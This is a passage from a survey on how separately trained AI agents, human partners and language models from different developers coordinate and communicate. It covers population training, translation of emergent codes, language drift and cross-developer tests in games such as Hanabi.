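A third agent makes opposite codes hard to maintain, because it has to understand both partners. If it reads all messages the same way, the partners have to send their messages the same way too.

This argument depends on agents that take turns as sender and receiver. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of agents that forage together, found that two agents trained only with each other could end up with codes that were not interchangeable. In populations of three, agents could understand copies of themselves, although they had never trained with one. Earlier work, by contrast, had found that larger populations used less similar languages because receivers learned each sender's own code. *From Grunts to Lexicons* suggests that the difference may come from the earlier set-up, where messages went in only one direction. *On the role of population heterogeneity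 in emergent communication* (2022) found that enlarging a community was not enough to consistently improve its language.

Sharing a code within a population doesn't help its agents understand outsiders either, because a population of a hundred agents settles on one arbitrary code, just as a pair does. With three objects and five symbols, two populations have the same 1 in 60 chance of agreeing as two pairs.

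*Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) demonstrated this with separately trained communities, which developed separate codes. The researchers then connected two communities of ten agents each. Each possible pair of agents from different communities had a 0.2 probability of training together, which gives about 20 pairs. The codes converged, but the agents kept learning after contact, so the experiment shows how two groups can merge their codes over time, not how their members could understand each other when they first meet.

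In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of agents as an alternative to Other-Play, but colour hints still meant different things in each. They also trained agents one after another, each learning to play as well as possible with all the earlier ones. While overall scores were still low, agents from separate runs already did clearly worse with each other than with their own partners, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the method was unlikely to work.

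### Training one agent to recognise conventions

A population is more useful if its members keep different conventions and another agent practises with all of them. That agent has to work out its partner's convention from the first few moves. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), which tests population training in Hanabi, lists six ways to divide the goals between a main agent and its training partners. In some, the partners learn to play well with themselves, and in others with the main agent or with both. Partners that train only with the main agent have little incentive to keep their own conventions, so the main agent could end up practising with partners that have already adapted to it.

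Covering arbitrary codes by training varied partners takes many training runs. If a developer trains 20 separate partners for the game with 60 codes, a stranger's code will match one of theirs only 29 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the agent needs a general skill of reading unfamiliar codes, which it may not learn from 20 examples. Channel permutation creates every relabelling of a single partner's code without further training runs. Training a population is worthwhile where conventions differ in ways that shuffling labels cannot produce, such as who goes first or which of several plans to follow.

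Sriraman and colleagues add that some partners can adapt too. An agent trained only with partners that can't adapt learns to follow whatever convention its partner uses, even when that partner could switch to a better one. Sriraman and colleagues compare two adaptable agents to two people who speak overlapping sets of languages and try a few before settling on the one that suits them both.

ConventionPlay trains agents at three levels. It begins with a population of self-play agents that each follow one convention, pairs them all with each other, and groups those that do well with the same partners. At the next level, it trains agents to adapt to some of these conventions but never to all of them. The final agent trains with partners from both earlier levels, so it has to test whether its partner can follow it to a better convention, and adopt the partner's convention if it can't.

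Grouping partners by convention also makes it possible to give rare conventions as much weight in training as common ones. Some conventions turn up in many training runs and others in few, so an agent that meets partners in those proportions gets little practice with the rare ones. In a matching game with a very uneven population, giving each convention equal weight raised the score by up to 40 per cent.

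Sriraman and colleagues tested ConventionPlay in three tasks. In the first, two agents try to pick the same option in each of twenty trials. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object together and have to follow the same plan out of five. The table gives normalised scores from the tests where every convention had a different value. The ConventionPlay scores are for the version that finds groups by clustering, and the other columns show the best of seven competing methods in each case.

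| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best other | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

ConventionPlay did better with adaptive partners in all three tasks, but its testing takes time. With a partner that stuck to the worst option in the matching game, it tried alternatives for three to six trials, while most other agents accepted that option within three. Sriraman and colleagues put the performance loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5 per cent, but in a version of Task-Relay where only some plans differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 against 81.3 for the best other method.

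Two adaptive agents can also fail to coordinate because each is responding to the other. In Task-Relay, agents trained with other methods often waited for their partner to commit to a plan while the partner waited for them. In the matching game, if both agents copy the other's last choice, they swap choices forever and never match. This may be why ConventionPlay did better with adaptive partners in that game than the best other method (about 86 against 72), even when all options were equally good. Two agents that both tried to adopt the other's message code could swap codes in the same way. Fixed roles prevent this. In Cope and Schoots's game, the student adapts while the permutation-trained teacher keeps its code.

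None of these tasks has a message channel. The agents had to agree on actions, and they had only a handful of conventions to find. On a free channel, all one-to-one codes have equal value, so steering toward a particular one would gain nothing. A training population could also cover only a tiny share of the possible codes unless the vocabulary was very small.

### Building a dictionary from recordings

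If a developer can record a team at work, a newcomer can study the team's code before joining. In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) set this up as a problem in which one agent replaces a member of an existing team. The newcomer's developer has a simulator of the task and a set of recordings. Each entry contains what the sender saw, the message it sent, what the receiver saw and what the receiver did. The newcomer can't practise with the team, so it has to do well in its first episode.

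A network can learn to imitate the agent it will replace by training on recordings to predict which message or action that agent would choose in each situation. But competent agents rarely get into difficult situations, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. After one mistake, the imitator can end up in a situation the recordings don't cover and make more mistakes.

Cope and McBurney's alternative separates learning the code from learning the rest of the task. The developer first trains a new team by self-play in the simulator, where its members learn the task and develop their own code. One of them then learns to translate between this code and the old team's. Suppose a recording shows that the old team's sender saw the cup and sent C. If the developer's own agent would have sent A when shown the cup, then C translates to A.

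A neural network learns the dictionary, and it can take the situation into account as well as the message. For a recorded message $m$, the translator $\tau$ learns to make

$$\tau(o^r,m)\approx\sigma'(o^s),$$

where $o^s$ is what the sender saw, $o^r$ is what the receiver saw, and $\sigma'$ is the rule by which the developer's own agent picks messages. A second translator works in the other direction. When the newcomer joins the old team, it translates each message it receives into its own code and acts on it as usual. Before it sends a message, it translates that into the team's code.

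Cope and McBurney tested both methods in a small grid where three agents communicate using five symbols. Each agent has to reach a goal whose approximate location only a teammate knows. Given recordings of 100 episodes, imitators and translators did about as well as the original team member. The researchers then kept only the recordings in which that member was in the first two of the grid's five columns. The imitators did much worse, but the translators did as well as before because they had learned to move around the whole grid in their own training.

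In a harder game, two agents communicate with 16 symbols, and each steers towards a goal that only its partner can see. Translators did well with very few recordings, but imitators did better when there were many, possibly because a translator has to express everything in its own code, which may lack a distinction that the old team makes. When the researchers added a pit in the middle that drivers had to avoid, the translators' scores hardly changed, while the imitators' scores dropped sharply, even with 1,000 recorded episodes.

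These results measure how well the team did, not how many messages the newcomer understood, but they are encouraging about how much data a newcomer needs. If each of 16 symbols has one meaning and all are equally common, a listener needs about 54 independent messages on average to hear every symbol at least once. The real number is higher because neighbouring messages in an episode tend to be alike, but an episode of up to 200 steps contains many messages. A listener needs more messages to learn a code whose symbols change meaning with the situation.

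Cope and McBurney also tried the method with a person. One user steered both cars in 70 episodes, and the researchers doubled the data by swapping the cars' roles. The user hadn't sent any messages, so the researchers treated each car's action as an order from its partner, such as "turn clockwise". They then drove a car while following orders from a translator, an imitator or a program that sent random orders, without knowing which. Only the translator's orders helped. This shows that a translator can learn to give useful instructions from a small amount of human data, but the instructions were in plain English, so the drivers didn't have to learn a foreign code.

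### Translating without matched examples

Building a dictionary this way requires a record of what the sender saw when it sent each message. A developer who can record another company's radio traffic may have no access to its robots' cameras. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) tried to translate messages into English without such a record, using one collection of recorded messages and a separate one of ordinary image captions. The captions were not matched to the messages.

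The messages came from a referential game in which a sender saw a photograph and a receiver had to find it among ten. Each message had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The translator started from a pretrained language model and learned mainly by back-translation. It turned a message into English, turned the English back into a message, and adjusted itself to recover the original. It did the same with English captions, translating them into messages and back. This can work if the two languages describe similar things with similar frequencies, because a translation that keeps those patterns is more likely to let the model recover the original.

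The English captions came from a collection of about 592,000, five for each image. The researchers compared each translation with the five captions of the photograph that the sender had seen and used the score for the closest match. The translations averaged between 6.08 and 9.21 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, depending on how similar the other photographs in the game were. Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.071. The same system scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English, though it had only 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from.

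A different measure uses a network called CLIP to score how well a text fits an image. Real captions scored 0.29, translations scored between 0.176 and 0.191, and translations of untrained agents' messages, which are meaningless, scored 0.15. The translations therefore closed between 18 and 29 per cent of the gap between the meaningless messages' score and that of real captions. Many translations were fluent and about the right kind of scene but wrong in the details. One photograph showed a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal, but the translation described a child there instead.

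Some of the improvement over untrained agents may come from better English rather than better understanding. A translator that ignored the messages and wrote typical captions would still share some words with the real captions, and the untrained agents' messages may have led it to write poor sentences. Assigning the trained agents' messages to the wrong photographs would test this. The messages do contain some information, however, since in a separate check with photographs of single objects, a simple classifier predicted the object's category from the message fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.64 over 12 categories.

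Each code also needed its own translator. Codes from different seeds of the same game showed almost no correlation in which photographs were translated well. Training a translator took about 48 hours, twice as long as training the agents. The paper leaves open whether the agents themselves could use the translations. One test would be to translate a message into English and back, then check whether the receiver still picks the right photograph.

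### Choosing between the routes

The methods differ mainly in the evidence they need and in what they expect of the stranger:

| Route | Evidence about the code | What the stranger has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson at the start | Objects that both agents see | Demonstrate its code |
| Practice with varied partners | Results of the first rounds | Keep to a convention, or adapt |
| Dictionary from recordings | Messages with what the sender saw and the receiver did | Keep the recorded code |
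| Translation without matched examples | Many messages, and English texts about similar things | Keep the recorded code |

Learning from results costs mistakes, which a lesson avoids. Suppose a sender uses one symbol for each of N equally common intents, and the receiver learns the true intent after each round. When a new symbol arrives and k intents are still unassigned, the receiver guesses right with probability 1/k. Over the whole code it will make

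$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{k-1}{k}=N-\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\Big)$$

mistakes on average, which is 1.2 for three intents, 7.1 for ten and 95 for a hundred. If the receiver only learns whether it was right, it will make more. This may be acceptable when a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but not when two vehicles are trying to avoid a collision.

Recordings of a stranger's messages let a newcomer make its mistakes before the two agents meet, and they work even if the stranger cannot adapt at all. But they cover only one version of the stranger. If its developer retrains it from a new seed, its code will probably change, and the old dictionary will give wrong translations without any warning. If the two agents can see some of the same objects, the newcomer could check its dictionary against the first few messages before relying on it.

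## Human partners and human language

When the unfamiliar partner is a person, a developer may have no recordings to learn from, and few people would want to take a lesson for every machine they work with. Developers can instead train agents in a language people already know.

### Why people are harder partners than another seed

Agents from different runs of Off-Belief Learning cooperate well because the method leads them to nearly the same policy. A person has not gone through that training or agreed to it, so a method that makes agents predictable to each other may not make them predictable to people.

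People also bring their own conventions. A person will take a red light to mean "stop", so if a team of agents happens to use red for "go", the person will misread it every time. A receiver from another seed could have learned any code, so it will read some messages correctly by luck. In the 2020 Hanabi test, the self-play agent scored less than half as many points with people as with other agents.

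People don't all share one set of conventions either. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes Hanabi games between strangers who played under random usernames. Across all partners, two AI agents built with the help of human game records outscored human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours, though the experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. This suggests that even skilled people find it hard to play with a wide range of strangers, although the groups were small and the standard errors large.

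### What a shared language settles

On a free channel, a sender and a receiver can both swap A and C without any loss. If the receiver is a person who knows English, only the sender can make such a swap. Write $\rho_h(m)$ for what the person takes message $m$ to mean. A sender that uses "cup" for the cup succeeds because

$$\rho_h(\text{“cup”})=\text{cup}.$$

If an agent swaps the words "cup" and "key" when talking to a person, it fails with both objects, because the person still gives each word its usual meaning. The possible codes therefore no longer work equally well, and two developers who have never met can both train their agents to say "cup" for a cup.

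Agents trained through reward alone won't learn to use words as people do. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker that learned from scratch together with its listener succeeded 98 per cent of the time with that listener, but 50 per cent of the time with people, which is no better than guessing.

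Examples of human language teach agents only the words they cover. Suppose people have ten words for ten objects, and a developer has examples of four. Through self-play, the agents can learn to use each of the other six words for a different object, but they can't learn which object people use each word for. If they assign the six words at random, one will match human usage on average, so a person would understand the agents' words for five of the ten objects. Two separately trained teams would also agree on five on average.

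A shared vocabulary also does not determine which facts a speaker should mention. Human listeners picked the right one of two scenes 81 per cent of the time when a human speaker sent a randomly chosen human-written caption of it, and 97 per cent of the time when the speaker could see both scenes and choose a caption that told them apart. Agents can learn to make this kind of choice through reward training, but the training can also change how they use the words.

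### Imitation before reward

In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave the name supervised self-play to methods that train agents both to imitate examples of a target language and to earn reward together as sender and receiver. Researchers had often let agents invent a code first, hoping to translate it into human language later. Lowe and colleagues tested whether that was the right order.

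The agents were small networks that played two games. In the first, the sender described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and the target language had one word per value. In the second, the receiver had to find one of ten photographs from a description, and the target language was English. In both games, agents did best when they used all their examples for imitation before starting self-play.

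The order of self-play and learning from people matters. Suppose self-play has led a receiver to read "lamp" as the cup, "cup" as the key and "key" as the lamp. If it then learns from human examples that "cup" means the cup, it has two words for the cup, "cup" and "lamp", and none for the key. A receiver that learns "cup" from people first can keep that meaning during self-play, because using it is already rewarded. Lowe and colleagues saw this problem in a small game with ten words, where imitating people after self-play left agents with more than one word for the same thing.

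Even well-designed invented languages prepared an agent poorly for learning the target language. The researchers wrote 50 languages with the same structure as the target but different words, and trained an agent on all of them. To reach 95 per cent accuracy, that agent then needed three times as many examples of the target language as an agent built from 50 teams that had started with imitation.

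Imitation also has to continue after self-play begins. In the photograph game, agents that imitated first and then only played did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Each round of self-play usually made the alternating agents worse at English, but the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. Freezing the sender during self-play helped slightly. The alternating schedules differed little in performance, and Lowe and colleagues are unsure whether the schedules would rank the same way in other tasks.

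Lazaridou and colleagues had already used alternation in a version of their 2016 game with two photographs, where the sender switched between playing the game and learning the usual names of objects. Many of its symbols then matched ordinary words, so the researchers could replace the trained receiver with people and show them those words.

Training on the same examples didn't make separately trained teams fully compatible. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 teams from different seeds with the same 10,000 examples. When they paired agents across teams, scores were uneven, and agents did slightly better with their own partners. Training one new agent to imitate all 50 improved its understanding of English. A majority vote among the 50 worked better still, but it requires running all of them.

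### Words that change their use

Language drift happens when reward training moves agents away from the way people use a language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that train only to complete a task.

Agents that train together can start using an ordinary word to mean something else. One of the speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues trained in 2020 began to use "tree" to mean the ground, and described a scene as "the tent is in the tree". A listener that trains with the speaker can learn the new meaning too, so the pair loses no reward, but a person would think the tent was in a tree.

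Drift can be harder to spot when the message is true. In an experiment by the same researchers, a speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike wore a hat in both scenes. People had to guess which scene it meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The pair had evidently attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

The researchers then let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the scene, which ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions. When they used reward to train only this choice, the speaker succeeded 88 per cent of the time with its own listener and 92 per cent with people. When they also used reward to train how both agents processed images, success with the listener rose to 96 per cent, but success with people fell to 88 per cent.

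### Penalties and other restraints

A common way to limit drift is to subtract a penalty for leaving the language. The developer first trains a model $\pi_0$ on human text, then trains a copy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}[r(m)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(m)$ is the reward for message $m$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the copy always sends one message in some situation, the penalty there is $-\beta\log\pi_0(m)$. A garbled sentence to which the original model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs 6.9β, while an ordinary one with a probability of 1 in 10 costs 2.3β. The penalty therefore discourages odd sentences, but it does little against a private meaning for "Mike has a hat", because that sentence is perfectly ordinary.

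Lazaridou and colleagues compared several restraints on pairs of similar scenes, with 400 human judgements per speaker. The success rates were:

| Speaker's training | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward together | 0.94 | 0.71 |
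| Reward chooses among captions from a frozen model | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Training the speaker on captions and then by reward made it worse with people than training it on captions alone, and the penalty only partly corrected this. The most successful method left the captioning model unchanged. That model drafted 20 captions, and a second network, trained by reward, picked the one most likely to lead a listener to the right scene. This prevents reward from changing how the model writes, but it only works if one of the drafts is suitable.

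Another restraint is to freeze the listener so that it can't adapt to a private convention. When the researchers trained speakers with a frozen listener that had already learned from human captions, the speaker with the penalty improved its score with people from 0.69 to 0.75. The score of the speaker that chose among drafts hardly changed, at 0.87. A speaker could still learn to exploit a frozen listener's mistakes.

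*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found the same weakness in rewards for natural-sounding text. In a translation game, such a reward reduced drift somewhat but didn't preserve meaning, and agents overused common grammatical words. Adding a reward that tied the text to images addressed the meaning directly. Lu and colleagues instead repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved task scores in both a small signalling game and translation.

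Language drift can affect whether separately trained models understand each other, because two models that start with the same language may drift in different directions. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested for this in the reasoning that small language models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) wrote for school mathematics problems. They trained five copies of each of three models with reward for correct answers only, and another five to imitate written solutions, varying the random seed within each group of five. They then cut each copy's reasoning short at several points and had the other four copies in its group predict its answer without seeing the problem.

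For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reward had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation did. For Qwen, the opposite was true. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen's ability to solve many of the problems before training, so it had less need to learn new behaviour. But the imitators had all learned from the same solutions, which would make their reasoning alike anyway, and no model had to read its own reasoning for comparison. The experiment suggests that reward training can make models' reasoning harder for one another to follow, but it isn't a full cross-play test, and the reasoning was not written as messages to a partner.

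### Mixed teams with a taught language

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the most direct evidence on whether a taught language helps separately trained agents work together. Its agents hunt two prey in teams of four, and each sees only a five-by-five area around itself. Their language has six words: "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center". A hand-written program supplies the correct description of whatever an agent sees, and the agent learns to produce it by reducing

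$$-\sum_k\log\hat p(t_k\mid o,t_0,\dots,t_{k-1}),$$

where $o$ is what the agent sees, $t_k$ is a word in the description and $\hat p$ is the probability the agent gives that word. At the same time, agents learn to match descriptions to observations, and reward trains their movements.

The researchers ran each method seven times and built mixed teams from the best runs. With a letter for each run, the mixtures were AAAA, AAAB, AABB, AABC and ABCD, so the last had one agent from each of the four best teams. The results were:

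| Method | What the agents send | Success as the mix grows |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nothing | Falls slightly |
| Taught language | Words | Falls moderately, but stays highest in every mix |
| LangGround | Four numbers, trained to match a description | Falls clearly |
| Autoencoder | Two numbers, trained to preserve what the sender saw | Falls clearly |
| Ungrounded code | Two numbers, trained by reward alone | Falls clearly |

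LangGround lost about as much as the ungrounded code, even though it learned from the same kind of descriptions as the agents with the taught language. The researchers adapted the version in this experiment from an earlier method. A separate network first learns to turn each description into a list of four numbers. Training then penalizes an agent's messages for their distance from the correct description's list, while reward also shapes the messages.

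The paper suggests that this doesn't keep the code consistent enough for agents from other teams to understand it. One likely reason is that a message only has to be close to its target. Each team's receivers can adjust to their own senders' small errors, but another team's errors will be different. Words remove such errors, because every sender that picks "north" sends the same symbol. If each run also trained its own network for the descriptions, the target numbers could differ between teams too.

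LangGround's messages were poorly separated. The researchers grouped them by the description they should convey and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The messages scored 0.06, compared with 0.59 for the internal signal that determines the words of agents with the taught language.

Success still fell moderately with the taught language. The paper gives misunderstood messages and clashing habits of movement as possible causes, and says they are hard to separate. Language lessons also helped agents that had no communication channel, apparently by teaching them to notice where prey was. Testing mixed teams of these silent agents would help show how much of the fall in success came from movement alone.

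All the mixtures came from a few training runs, so a different set of seeds could change the size of the falls.

The researchers also checked whether agents would respond to messages from outside the team. They placed agents on an empty grid and inserted messages such as "prey north" by hand. The agents generally became more likely to move in the stated direction, though the effect was less clear for "west" because they already tended to move that way. This suggests that a person could direct the agents, but the test had no human participants.

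### Tests with people

People can also learn a little of an artificial code if its structure helps them. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) had people work with agents that sent a limited number of symbols. People learned the code faster and better when the symbols were points in a learned space, where related messages can lie close together, than when all the symbols were equally different from one another.

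For shared physical tasks, a varied environment may help as much as a shared language. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, give the example of two agents that must step onto different goal squares. In a fixed layout, agents trained by self-play may learn that red always goes up and blue always goes down, while agents from another training run learn the reverse. These habits stop working if the goals and starting places change every episode.

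The researchers applied this to Overcooked, using a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Each agent trained only by self-play, in kitchens that kept changing. When paired with people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a varied population, and people rated them as better partners than agents trained by any of the other methods. The participants could not exchange messages with the agents, so the result concerns habits of action.

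### Stand-ins for human players

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces programs that stand in for human Hanabi players. The researchers had records of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site whose players follow the H-Group conventions, a documented family of strategies.

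Each stand-in began as a network that predicted a player's next move from everything the player had seen and done. These imitators often failed in unfamiliar situations. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers trained them further by self-play, while a penalty kept their moves close to the original imitator's. With $\mathcal{L}_{play}$ for the usual self-play training loss, $\pi_{BC}$ for the imitator and $\pi$ for the stand-in, the training minimised

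$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{play}+\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_{BC}\,\|\,\pi),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. This is the same idea as the penalty for leaving a language, applied to a style of play. It cut zero scores to at most 0.34 per cent of games. The two-player stand-ins still predicted the exact human move 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 and 71 per cent for the imitators they came from. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

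Other developers get only 3,079 of the recorded games. They must register an experiment in advance and can then play 1,000 games with stand-ins that run on the organisers' computers, which makes it hard to tune an agent to them. The first average scores, out of 25, were:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained with an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
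| Trained with a varied population | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Built like the stand-ins, from the released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitator of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Trained with an imitator of all the games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| The stand-ins themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

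The best two-player agent used no human data. But the method that trains an agent with an imitator improved from 19.41 to 22.59 when it had all the human game records, so human games help if there are enough of them. Other-Play had an average of 13.91 but a median of 19, which means many of its games went well while others scored zero.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, had no special training in Hanabi and read the game state as text. A written description of the conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91 but made little difference with three players. It played only 100 games in each test, and results for a model from early 2025 are weak evidence about current ones.

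Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins must ultimately be tested in play with real people. The existing checks mainly compare the stand-ins with records of games between people who knew the same conventions. The two-player games in those records averaged 23.09 points and none scored zero, so they contain little evidence of what people do when a partner plays strangely. In such situations, the stand-ins rely partly on habits learned in self-play, which may differ from people's.

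The researchers argue that the conventions still allow varied play because people combine and adapt them, but someone who has never visited the site may read a hint quite differently. Unlike people, the stand-ins don't learn from one game to the next, though they can respond to a partner's earlier moves within a game. Developers also can't use them to find out whether people would want the agent as a partner. The studies by Siu and colleagues showed that good scores don't guarantee that.

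## AI systems built by different developers

In almost all the tests so far, one laboratory built both agents, and most of the agents were small networks that had to invent their messages. Commercial agents often start from large language models, and their developers can publish specifications or talk to each other before release. Whether the laboratory results apply to commercial agents depends on what the developers have agreed on.

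### What developers might agree on

Zero-shot coordination assumes that developers agree on a training method. Wolski and colleagues found an encouraging result for Other-Play agents from different implementations, but in only one game. For language models, a shared method can be as simple as a paragraph that every developer adds to its agents' instructions.

When developers agree on a message standard, some messages have a published meaning, and the free-channel results don't apply to them. For example, if a standard defines "accepted" and "rejected", an agent can no longer swap the two without a loss. The results still apply to anything the standard leaves undefined.

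When developers agree on nothing in advance, their agents face the problem of ad hoc teamwork. But two language models have learned the same human languages, so they begin with far more in common than two networks that started from random weights.

### What a shared language leaves open

Models from different companies share ways of inferring what a message implies, as well as the meanings of words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, paired models from four developers in a game where one player shows one of its own cards to point out a card in its partner's hand. Sometimes the best hint shares nothing with the target, so the partner has to infer that the player would have given a different hint for a card with a closer match. The models did about as well as people had in an earlier study, though each pairing played each type of hand only three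 times.

Joint training could gradually reduce this advantage. Suppose one company rewards its warehouse agents for finishing jobs quickly with short messages, and they shorten "aisle 4 is blocked" to "4b". Another company's agents might use "4b" for shelf 4, level b. This example is extrapolated from the language drift seen in smaller experiments. No published test seems to have trained several teams of language models, swapped their members and measured what the newcomers understood. Such a test should also pair each trained agent with the original model, to check whether the agent's messages had drifted from ordinary English.

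Agents can hold different unstated assumptions even if they have had no joint training. Hayler and colleagues also had language models play a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. In a common failure, both players understood the literal hint, but the player who received it assumed that its partner wanted every hinted card played, and the partner did not share that assumption.

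### One signal with two natural meanings

The clearest test across developers used the cat, dog and light game, in the version that deducts 5 points for showing the animal. This safe option earns 5 points in total, compared with 10 for a shared light code.

Hayler and colleagues asked five models from five developers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) to write programs that play both roles. The instructions explained that each program would have to play with independently written ones. Every model received the same description of the game, so they shared the labels "cat", "dog", "on" and "off". The limit that Treutlein and colleagues proved for strangers without shared labels therefore didn't apply, and the programs could all have used one light code. Their average scores were:

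| Instructions | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game and test only | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| With a shared principle | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

Without the principle, 51 per cent of the games between different developers' programs ended with a score of zero or less. Many programs derived a code from the order of the words, but they did not all use the same order. Some matched "cat, dog" to "on, off", so "on" meant the cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "on" meant the dog. Translating the game could also cause a mismatch, because the word for cat comes before the word for dog alphabetically in English but after it in German.

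The models also disagreed when they chose each move themselves instead of writing a program. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, the receiver, called it the natural convention to use "on" for the dog, and guessed wrong.

How well a model's programs worked with each other did not predict how well they worked with other developers' programs. Gemini's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other but −1.63 with those of other developers. Claude's programs scored −7.50 with each other. Each same-model score comes from only three pairs of programs, so the exact values are unreliable, but they show that even two copies of one model may not share a code.

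Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made its communication worse. When GPT-5.2 chose its own moves, they showed which animal it had seen about 75 per cent of the time. This fell to about 5 per cent after the researchers told it that the same model would play both roles. It switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to identify the animal.

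The shared principle was to avoid any signalling code that agents could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles they could reverse. It cut the failure rate in games between agents from different developers from 51 to 1 per cent. It also worked when four models chose their own moves. All 16 pairings had an average score of exactly 5, though each played only five games.

The principle can make agents too cautious. In another game, the first player can signal which of two cards it holds by choosing action A or C. Either way of matching actions to cards can earn 10, and a safe action earns 8. Different developers' programs averaged 9.53 without the principle, because nearly all of them matched A to card 1 and C to card 2, and 7.10 with it. Agents can safely use an arbitrary code if they all find it equally obvious, but a model's confidence that a code is obvious isn't good evidence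 that others will agree.

More capable models don't reliably avoid the mistake. The small model Qwen3-14B almost always chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking relied on the light. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 showed the animal 74 per cent of the time, up from 0 at the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11 per cent of the time, even at the highest setting.

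### When agents can talk freely

A single light signal leaves no room for questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied full conversations between 11 models from seven providers on 32 tasks. Each agent had half the information, and the pair could exchange up to 50 messages. The researchers measured the loss from working together as

$$\text{loss}=s_{\text{solo}}-s_{\text{pair}},$$

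where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is a model's score when it has all the information and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the score of two copies that have half each. They ran each condition 50 times.

When working in pairs, the weakest models succeeded about half as often as they did alone, while stronger models had a smaller drop. Every model's success rate dropped most on spatial tasks, such as finding a path, and least on tasks where it had to satisfy a list of constraints. In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that neither had seen, didn't ask for missing information, didn't combine their halves of the information, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these four faults reversed a substantial part of the drop.

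These losses occurred between copies of one model, so different codes can't be the main cause. Testing whether pairing models from different developers adds a further loss requires accounting for each model's skill. If copies of one model score 0.8 together and copies of another score 0.6, a mixed pair that scores 0.7 shows no sign of extra misunderstanding. Sun and colleagues report that the loss in mixed pairs was closer to the stronger model's loss than to the midpoint between the two models' losses. This suggests that in free conversation, the quality of the conversation matters more than who built the partner.

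*The Collaboration Gap* supports this with an earlier set of models. Its agents each saw about half of a maze and had to agree on every move. Results depended heavily on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating its starting position and asking for the missing cells, whereas the weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but proposed no coordinate system. Much of the gap closed when a strong model wrote the first few messages before a weaker one took over. Defining terms at the start works like the lesson in Cope and Schoots's game, except that the agents can teach each other in English.

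### Passing vectors between models

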